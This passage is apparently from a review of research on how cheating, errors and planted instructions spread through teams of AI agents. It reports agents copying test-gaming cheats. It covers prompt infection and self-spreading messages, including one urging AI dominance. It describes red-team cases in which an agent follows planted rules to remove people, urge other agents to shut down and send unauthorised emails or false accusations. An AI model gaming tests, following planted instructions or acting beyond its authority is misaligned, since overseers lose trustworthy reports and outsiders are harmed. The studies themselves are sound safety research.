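Evidence from a model's internal activity is weaker. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads this activity, to recognise when Llama-3.1-8B had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, but the two confidence intervals overlap.

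Neither explanation fully accounts for the results of a further experiment, in which Vaid placed a note above the accepted code acknowledging that the test was wrong. With the note, GPT-4.1 copied the cheat in 44% of cases instead of 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 32% instead of 61%. GPT-5.6 Luna changed less, from 95% to 81%. Copying fell even though the label and the code were both still there. Some agents may have copied because they took an accepted solution as evidence that the test was right and the description wrong. If so, part of the "cheating" was a misjudgement about what the task required.

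### Warnings from honest agents

A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule sharply reduced cheating, as long as the cheat carried no label. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated without the warning and 18 of 84 cheated with it. A message from the cheater recommending the approach had no effect (53 of 84). In another experiment, agents saw a record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two.

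The same chat warning was less effective when the cheat was labelled "accepted". After reading it, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The warning's location also mattered. An honest agent's ABORT note inside the record left copying almost unchanged, at 78 of 84 compared with 81. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach a team before the system accepts the work, and offers this as one reason why agents in a Google DeepMind research swarm reported a cheat but failed to stop it. The advice about timing is an inference, because the experiment varied the label and not the order of events.

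Vaid also recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable problems. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved performance on those problems but prevented only some of the cheating.

### Whether the cheating carries over

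Vaid also gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

The effect hardly passed through written notes. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% in the control group. With 168 agents in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size. Starting a fresh agent removed most of the carry-over, so most of it seems to depend on the conversation itself. The notes covered only one earlier problem, so this result may not apply to a memory that a team builds up over months.

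### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one agent's cheating could spread beyond a small team. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. In some networks, the planted honest agents also posted warnings.

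When the honest agents stayed silent on the first of two problems, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% did three rounds later. With warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours shared neighbours, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

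On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though their networks also contained a planted cheater. These agents account for a third of the experiment's 9,167 sessions. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from one programming problem, and the other problem is equally good evidence that cheating can fail to spread at all.

Part of the rise on the first problem was not copying either. Each network had 191 live agents, so 11% is about 21 of them, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. At least 15 of the 21 must have cheated without seeing anyone else do it. Seeing honest work fail may be enough to start some agents cheating. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record.

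### A simple model of contagion

Epidemiologists describe the early spread of a disease by the number of new cases that each case causes:

new cases per case = contacts × chance of transmission

Suppose each cheating agent's work reaches six other agents, and each copies the cheat with probability 0.1. Each cheater then produces 0.6 new cheaters on average. Ten cheaters lead to about six more, those six to between three and four, and the cheating dies out. Each original cheater accounts for an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases, including itself. If the probability is 0.3, each cheater produces 1.8 new cheaters on average, and ten lead to about 18, then 32, then 58. Cheating is likely to keep spreading when each cheater produces more than one new cheater on average, but it can still die out by chance. At a probability of 0.3, a lone cheater has a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of passing the cheat to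 nobody.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) adapt this model to agents. They count only the contacts an agent makes while still misbehaving, so correcting or isolating it sooner lowers the number. They warn against inferring the result from a one-step test, because repeated contacts, shared causes and the limited size of a group all shift the threshold.

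In Vaid's networks, the estimated number of new cases per case depends on how many cheating neighbours each agent had. Multiplying six neighbours by the 44% rate gives 2.6, which would mean rapid growth. But 44% is the rate for agents with *at least one* cheating neighbour, and many may have had several. If an agent with three cheating neighbours cheats 44% of the time, and each neighbour acts independently, the chance per contact is only about 18%. A quarter of the agents were also planted honest ones that could never cheat, leaving about 4.5 of the six neighbours susceptible. With both corrections, the estimate falls to about 0.8, below the threshold of one.

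The corrected figure is no better as an estimate, because it relies on a guess at the number of cheating neighbours. Agents also saw the same neighbours round after round, and some cheated for reasons unrelated to any neighbour. To measure the real value, an experimenter would have to record which agent copied which and how long each kept cheating.

### A study that ranks the models differently

Vaid planted most of the first cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, mostly at Meta, instead trained small open-weight models until they cheated by themselves. The team first trained the models on synthetic documents about testing software, then rewarded them for passing a grader they could fool. Two of these models served as sources. One learned a cheat that resembled ordinary test-support code, and the other learned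 one that looked unrelated to the task.

Fourteen other models then read 3, 5 or 10 passing submissions from a source, all written for different tasks, and wrote their own code. Hu and colleagues counted a cheat only if a detector found a known trick and the code passed the weak grader but failed a strict one. A manual check of 400 such cases confirmed them all. The table shows how often some of the models cheated after reading code from the source whose cheat looked more natural. The last column covers only tasks that a model failed at first and then retried with the grader's error messages.

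| Model | After 3 examples | After 10 examples | Retrying after failure, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

In Vaid's experiments the OpenAI models copied cheating and the Anthropic model did not, whereas in Hu and colleagues' study GPT-5.5 hardly copied at first and Claude Opus 4.7 usually did. The studies tested no commercial model in common, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Vaid's agents also could not pass honestly and had explicit permission to stop, while Hu and colleagues' agents faced problems that honest code could solve. An option to stop can affect models unequally. Zhong and colleagues found that it cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on one set of problems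 but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Even within Hu and colleagues' study, the ranking changes when agents retry after failing, as the last column shows. Neither Vaid's results nor Hu and colleagues' therefore support a general claim that one company's models resist contagion.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating persists after its source has left. Each new agent read passing code from the agent before it, and only the first had seen the source's work. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, which a model solved honestly in at most half of its attempts, cheating persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it grew, and agents justified the cheat in code comments more often and more persuasively as the chain went on.

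A formula from the paper shows why cheating spreads more easily when tasks are harder. Let *x* be the small share of passing code that contains a cheat, and let each agent read *k* examples. An agent sees a cheat with a probability of about *kx*, and then cheats with probability *θ*. Honest code passes with probability *u*. The share of cheats in the next round is therefore about *kθx/u*, so *kθ/u* is like the number of new cases per case in an epidemic. With five examples and *θ* = 0.1, it is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, so cheating declines. If they solve only 40%, it is 1.25 and cheating grows, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

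The formula assumes that nobody cheats without an example, which was not true of Vaid's first round. It also assumes that some honest code passes the tests, but no honest code could pass on Vaid's faulty problems, so every accepted entry in the record was a cheat. This is a reason to expect less spread in teams whose tests are sound and whose tasks are within their ability, because accepted honest work would dilute the cheats in their records.

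Cheats also spread through plans written in ordinary language. When the cheating agent with the more natural-looking cheat wrote the plans, every coding model that Hu and colleagues tested implemented some of its cheats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rarely copied cheating code, but it implemented cheats from the plans on 10% to 14% of problems. Several orchestrators also assigned more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of it, because they could see how often its code had passed.

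In Hu and colleagues' study, separate verifier agents reduced the number of cheats that left the team, in several cases to zero or nearly zero, although they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the weak grader. Review worked better in this study than Vaid's reviewer result might suggest, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Hu and colleagues measured whether a cheat reached the final product, while Vaid measured whether other agents copied it, and a reviewer can prevent one without preventing the other.

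### Ideas that ask to be copied

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a kind of spread that is much easier to stop. They studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on, ranging from a love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate humans. Over many generations, a language model rewrote the messages carrying these ideas, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They tested the messages in a coding team of six agents and in a chain where agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings.

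Some messages survived ten meetings, but harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on even the messages planted in its own instructions. Adding a short paragraph to an agent's standing instructions, warning of self-spreading ideas, gave almost complete protection. The warning still worked when the experimenters evolved new messages to defeat it, and warned agents sometimes talked the sender out of the idea. The messages also failed to spread through posts on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, though they note that their agents ran only briefly and in artificial settings.

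How often an agent passed the idea on depended heavily on where it had stored it. Agents that wrote it into a file that loads automatically at the start of every session passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. Vaid's weak result for written notes is consistent with this, since a note has little effect unless the next agent treats it as an instruction.

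Vaid's agents also had a standing rule, but most broke it after seeing an accepted cheat. The difference is probably that a self-spreading message must contain an unusual request, which a warned agent can recognise and refuse. An accepted cheat appears in the record as passing code, with no request to refuse, and passing the tests is close to what the agent was already trying to do. The success of a warning against mind viruses is therefore weak evidence that a similar warning would stop reward hacking.

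*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) tracked four language models through more than 3,500 games and found that they showed more antisocial traits after competitive play, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) often made this increase worse. Reinforcing traits that the model already had reduced it.

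## How do errors, planted instructions and hidden preferences pass along a chain of agents?

An agent that copies a cheat benefits because the cheat helps it pass its own task. Agents also pass on material that doesn't help them in this way. A coding agent may repeat a false statement it read in another agent's report, or forward an instruction that a stranger planted in a document. It may even pick up a preference for an answer from text that never mentions that answer. A false statement can spread without any agent breaking a rule. A planted instruction serves someone outside the team, and a reader would not recognise a hidden preference in the messages that pass it on.

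### False statements that become shared facts

Suppose the orchestrator in the discount-code project tells its team that the shop's prices include tax, when they do not. The coding agent writes its calculation accordingly, and the testing agent works out the expected results from the same statement. Every test passes even though the code is wrong, because the code and the tests share the orchestrator's error.

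Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process by following one false claim through a team. In their definition, an agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it does not count. The model uses these quantities:

- **s_i(t)** is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.
- **S(t)** is the average of s_i(t) over all agents, or the expected share of the team that has adopted the claim.
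- **a_ij** is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it does not. **A** is the full grid of these values.
- **β** is the chance that reading one colleague who relies on the claim leads an agent to adopt it in the next round.
- **δ** is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

The probability for each agent then changes from round to round as follows:

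s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β × a_ij × s_j(t))]

The part before the plus sign covers agents that already held the claim and keep it, and the rest covers agents that newly adopt it. The product ∏ runs over all the colleagues that agent i reads and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one colleague holding the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it, and an agent that reads four has an 84% chance (1 − 0.63⁴). The model treats the four as independent influences, even if they all got the claim from the same source.

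While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ. The spectral radius of A, ρ(A), measures how strongly the team's connections feed back on themselves. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a central agent exchanging messages with four workers. The ratio β × ρ(A) / δ is much like the number of new cases each case causes in an epidemic.

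This condition misses errors that spread through pipelines. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so there is no feedback to amplify an error, ρ(A) is 0, and the chain cannot meet the condition. The full formula still lets the claim move down the chain, and in the chain that Xie and colleagues tested, 92% of the agents ended up with the planted text. Xie and colleagues call the ratio a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

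The model's curves closely matched the measured ones, but the test was easy. Five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, and the fit adjusted two parameters to match four data points. The planted text was a random codeword, so the test measured whether agents repeated it, not whether they relied on a false belief. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs from their later attack experiments, the mean squared error was 0.029, or a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

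### What planted errors did in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted a false claim in teams built with six common software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. The teams' reviewers did not reliably stop the spread.

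Xie and colleagues present this as a test of accidental errors, but a hallucinated fact would not normally appear in an agent's standing instructions, which developers train agents to trust. The results were very different when the false claim arrived as an ordinary message. Without special framing, it reached the final product in at most 12% of runs in every setting but one, where the figure was 47%. When the experimenters presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it got through in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

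The apparent authority of a claim therefore mattered a great deal, and ordinary errors without it usually died out. The agent's position also mattered. In LangGraph, a framework where a supervisor directs the workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. An orchestrator's mistake is dangerous because its messages carry authority and every agent reads them.

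Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to reverse the longer a team builds on it. This is plausible, since later work depends on earlier work, but their experiment does not test it. They found that the number of "polluted" rounds rose from 1.0 when they intervened at step 2 to 3.9 when they intervened at step 6. But this number counts the erroneous work produced before the intervention, so it would rise even if late corrections worked perfectly.

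### Where the errors begin

In these experiments the error is already in place when the work starts. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) instead examines failures that arise in ordinary runs. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, it analysed more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: faults in system design, "inter-agent misalignment", and faults in checking the work. "Inter-agent misalignment" here means breakdowns in coordination, not agents pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions were recurring causes.

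A cascade can involve all three groups of faults. In the tax example, the wrong assignment is a design fault, the coding agent's failure to query it is a coordination fault, and tests that assume the same statement is true are a checking fault. A catalogue of failures can show an operator which mistakes are common, but not how far each one spreads. The propagation model describes spread, but not how often a first error occurs. Clearer delegation would reduce the number of first errors, while checks on messages would lower β.

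### Checking claims before they spread

Xie and colleagues built such a check, a program that reads every message between agents before delivery. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends back claims that contradict it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. It has three modes for handling claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast mode forwards them with a warning label, the balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies them all.

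The table compares the three modes with other safeguards. Results are averaged over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. A run is "clean" if its final product does not contain the claim. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost.

| Safeguard | Clean runs | Clean runs with a usable product | Tokens per usable clean run |
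|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Control of which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The message filter and the control on turns kept the false claim out, but mostly by stopping the team from finishing its job. Claim checking let the work continue because it removed individual claims and left the rest of the message intact.

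The averages make the new method look somewhat stronger than it is, because a third of the runs used the plainly stated claim, which rarely succeeded anyway. In the hardest case, with LangGraph and a claim presented as company policy, the fast mode kept only 58% of runs clean. The program also checked claims against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built themselves, and a team working on an unfamiliar problem may not have one. When the program could check claims but not block them or send them back, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no defence.

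### Instructions planted by an outsider

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that an agent will read. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari described a version that spreads between agents, which they called prompt infection. The planted text includes an instruction to pass it on, so an attacker who reaches one outward-facing agent may also reach agents that never read anything from outside. In their tests, GPT-4o ignored 66% of attempts and the older GPT-3.5 only 9%, but when GPT-4o did follow the planted text, it carried out the attack more reliably than GPT-3.5.

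Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that text can spread with almost no cooperation from agents when a shared memory stores it word for word. In their own mind-virus experiments, agents had to take up an idea and choose to pass it on. A message urging AI dominance over humans took hold in the six-agent coding team with DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but never with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A model that resists harmful content can still be distracted by a harmless idea. One such idea spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which wrote code for translating whale calls instead of doing their assigned work.

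These experiments started with the message in the first agent's standing instructions, so they test whether agents pass an idea on, not how easily an outsider could plant it. The idea spread less the further it had to travel. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, the idea seldom got past the second agent.

Ideas also changed as agents retold them. One message promoted American dominance on the grounds that the agents depended on American technology. Several meetings later, it had become a note about the common type of processor and operating system the agents ran on. Other messages also lost their ideology but spread as well as before. Messages that kept their meaning over many meetings usually got agents to copy the text exactly. An attacker therefore needs a message that keeps its meaning as well as spreading easily.

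Even successful messages seldom led to serious acts. In Gemini 3 Flash teams that took up the AI-dominance message, agents often wrote files to preserve the idea and discussed isolating others that had not joined. They issued a network command in support of the idea in only 1 of 20 trials, and the command did no real harm.

### Preferences carried by unrelated text

Prompting Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to love the number 613 also makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, although the prompt does not mention lions. Researchers call this subliminal prompting and do not fully understand why it happens. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a preference can pass between agents.

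The experimenters tried every three-digit number and, for each of ten animals, kept the ten numbers with the strongest effect. They then told the first of six agents to favour one of these numbers and to spread its love for that number. Each agent wrote to the next, and only the first received this instruction. Afterwards, the experimenters asked every agent for its favourite animal, with its part of the conversation still in view. They discarded conversations in which the target animal appeared, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

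Talking about numbers of any kind can change a model's answers, so Weckbecker and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the animal after a conversation about a linked number than after one about a random number. It covers three of the ten animals, and each value is an average over the ten linked numbers.

| Agent's place in the chain | Lion | Orangutan | Penguin |
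|---|---|---|---|
| First (received the instruction) | 20.2 | 79.4 | 3.4 |
| Second | 6.3 | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| Third | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The paper also reports much larger effects, including a 437-fold increase at the sixth agent for one animal. That figure compares the best of ten numbers with a model that has had no conversation, and random numbers also produced drastic increases in such extreme cases. Measured against random numbers, the average effect at the sixth agent was between 1.0 and 2.1 for all ten animals, and was statistically significant for three. The preference clearly reached the second and third agents, but little of it remained by the end of the chain.

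A preference for an animal is harmless, so Weckbecker and colleagues also tested truthfulness, using 684 multiple-choice questions that target common misconceptions. They compared numbers that had raised the model's accuracy with numbers that had lowered it. After a conversation in a chain of three agents, the average accuracy gap between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The last gap is statistically significant but amounts to about three questions out of 684. Talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% with a neutral prompt to about 75% or less after any of these conversations.

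The link between a number and an animal is specific to a model, so a chain of agents running on different models could pass along the number without the preference. Weckbecker and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in plain conversation without a real task. A person reading the messages would see agents praising a number for no reason, even if nothing revealed the connection to lions. The ICML conference lists *Thought Virus* with the subtitle "Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems", which fits the evidence better than the phrase "Viral Misalignment" in the preprint's subtitle.

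Hidden preferences can also pass through training, which is called subliminal learning. A model trained on text that another model wrote can take on a trait of that source model, even though the text does not seem to contain it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a propensity to hack in an agent task can transfer this way, but that the effect is sensitive to the precise set-up. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual method, which gives the source model its preference through a prompt, produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Training changes the model itself, so the trait remains after a conversation ends. Subliminal learning is therefore potentially more serious than a number passed in messages, but it requires someone to train one model on another's output.

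### Six agents in a live laboratory

The experiments described so far used short tasks and fixed scripts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let six agents run continuously while twenty AI researchers tried to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat platform Discord. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server.

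Each agent had an owner, an email account and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. It could also edit its own standing instructions. Even so, the agents showed little independence. People prompted most of what the agents did, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed directions even when told to act on their own.

The clearest case of a planted instruction involved Ash. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added harmful rules. When reminded to check the document, Ash followed them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without authorisation. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link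 and explained its purpose, although nobody had told it to. This exposed them to the planted rules, but the case does not show any of them obeying.

In a follow-up test after the two weeks, a false statement spread in a similar way. A researcher posing as Ash's owner described an invented emergency, accused a named person of planning violence, and asked Ash to tell as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking the researcher about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason.

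In another case, two agents, Ash and Flux, were asked to reply to each other's messages. They kept the conversation going for at least nine days and began designing a coordination protocol that no one had requested. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, but it had no set end point. In a separate case, a person asked Doug to teach Mira, another agent, how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed on Mira's machine, so the two agents compared their set-ups until they found a method that worked. Agents that adapt one another's advice this way can pass on bad practices as readily as useful ones.

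### Where the agents resisted

Several attacks failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to publish a disguised message that would have led other agents to leak their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the message, recognised its purpose and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions inside an image or claimed special authority in more than 14 variations. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to alter stored emails, even though it had earlier disclosed private details from the same mailbox to the same person.

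Communication between agents also spread caution, through the same kind of channel that had spread the constitution. A researcher had asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries in a shared channel. Nobody had asked them to discuss the request, but Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira replied that it would stop complying.

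Their agreement was less reliable in another case. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly judged the email to be a trick. But they confirmed this by messaging that Discord account, which could not have exposed a real takeover because the impostor would have received the messages. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account.

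Shapira and colleagues say their work was exploratory and not meant to estimate failure rates. One documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, and to disprove a claim that such agents never pass on harmful instructions, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. The successful attacks don't give a success rate either, because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and several of them failed to impersonate an owner before one found a way. The refusals also don't show how often agents would resist an attack, because a different approach might have worked.

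These cases are also not enough to rank the two models. Ash spread the constitution while running on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira exchanged warnings while running on Claude Opus 4.6. But the agents also had different owners, servers and histories, and faced different attacks. To isolate the effect of the model, an experimenter would have to run the same attack many times on both models and keep everything else constant.

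## Can a group drift into misbehaviour when no single agent starts it?

Most of the experiments so far began with something planted, such as a cheat, a false claim or a message written to spread, but a group can also go wrong without any of these. If each agent leans slightly towards one option and also tends to go along with the others (conformity), the group can end up making a choice that few of its members would make alone. The evidence for this collective drift comes mainly from simple games, so it shows more about how drift works than about how much harm it does.

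### A game with two words

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied drift with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Nobody asks the group to agree on one word, but almost every group ends up doing so.

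Both words in a pair earn the same points, so neither is a better answer. The experimenters used eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "straight" and "gay", because earlier research had found that models treat such words unequally. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1), and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to draw the agents' choices.

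In groups of 24, the result differed from the agents' first preferences in three ways:

- **Amplification.** Agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that leaning alone would suggest.
- **Induction.** Agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** Agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

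Agents that test as neutral can still form a biased group, because the test measures only an agent's first choice, when its memory is empty, and later choices depend on what the agent remembers. For instance, a model that starts out neutral might choose one word 60% of the time after a mismatch. Over hundreds of encounters, that small difference can decide which word the group adopts.

The size of the group changes the outcome too. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which word wins. Chance averages out in a large group, so the word favoured by the agents' responses to one another wins every time. The group size needed for this ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared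 only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would not have shown it.

Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a gap between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on. They state that this gap does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. A group that agrees on "gay" instead of "straight", for example, has harmed nobody. The finding matters for safety because the group's choice could not be predicted from the agents' first choices. When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual preferences, but QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

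### How a majority tips

Agents in the naming game meet in pairs and never see the whole group. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) instead showed each agent a list of what all the others supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as gun control versus gun rights and cats versus dogs, usually in groups of 50 agents. At each step, one agent read the list and declared which opinion it supported, with no memory of its own earlier choice.

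For almost all models and opinions, one formula fitted the agents' choices:

chance of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)])

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The other terms are as follows:

- **m** is the group's current opinion, calculated as the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B.
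- **β** is the strength of conformity. If it is 0, agents choose at random, and the larger it is, the more closely they follow the majority.
- **h** is the agents' own bias. A positive value favours A and a negative one favours B.

Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, whose atoms tend to line up with one another while an outside field pulls them in one direction.

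Suppose 50 coding agents must choose between running the full set of tests before each release (A) and running a shorter set (B). Let β = 2 and h = 0.1, so the agents lean slightly towards the full tests. The group tends to move towards A when the probability that the next agent chooses A is higher than the share of agents that already support A.

| Agents for A and B | m | Share supporting A | Chance the next agent chooses A | Group moves towards |
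|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 0 | 50% | 60% | A |
| 21 and 29 | −0.16 | 42% | 44% | A |
| 19 and 31 | −0.24 | 38% | 36% | B |
| 5 and 45 | −0.80 | 10% | 6% | B |

If fewer than about 30 of the 50 agents support the shorter tests (B), the agents' own leaning towards the full tests usually brings the group back to them. Above that tipping point, conformity outweighs the leaning, and the group settles with about 48 agents supporting the shorter tests, even though each of them would still choose the full tests 60% of the time in an evenly split group.

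Physicists call such a state metastable, because it can last for a very long time even though the agents' bias points the other way. It is possible only if β is above 1 and the bias h is small enough. With β at 2, h must be below about 0.27. If h were 0.3, an agent facing 45 supporters of B would choose A 12% of the time. That is more than the 10% who already support A, so the group would gradually return to A.

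A temporary minority can also push a group over the tipping point. By the same equations, about 15 stubborn agents, which always support B, would be enough to tip 50 agents that had settled on A. The 50 would keep supporting B after the 15 left, because each would see a majority for B. De Marzo and colleagues observed this with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, on the choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Evenly split groups moved to self-identification, but 35 stubborn agents switched the group to biological sex classification, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

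The formula placed more than 60% of the opinion pairs in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check these predictions, the experimenters tested 20 opinion pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. The groups that stayed on that side were generally the ones the formula had predicted would.

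These percentages measure how often a group could get stuck, not how often it would get there by itself. In the examples De Marzo and colleagues describe, evenly split groups moved towards the opinion the agents already favoured, and an unwelcome majority arose only from the starting conditions or from stubborn agents. The naming game is therefore better evidence that a group can depart from its members' preferences with no outside push, while the opinion experiment shows why such a departure can be hard to undo.

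The design also favoured conformity. The prompt contained little besides the list of other agents' opinions, with no reasons or evidence, and the experimenters kept step-by-step reasoning off or to a minimum. They estimated each model's bias from its answers in groups, so the measurements don't fully support their claim that agents are "perfectly aligned when tested alone". The S-shaped curve persisted across five rewordings of the prompt, but rewording could move an individual opinion pair into or out of the metastable region.

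### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also go wrong together without influencing one another. If they run on the same model and face the same situation, they may all make the same choice independently. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could create a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) and give it any name, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

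Agents that make the same choice can cause harm when the choice concerns a limited resource, rather than something like a story title. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that asked for a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Asking often can help one agent get its job through, but when every agent does it, the requests overwhelm the system, even if no agent copies another or intends harm.

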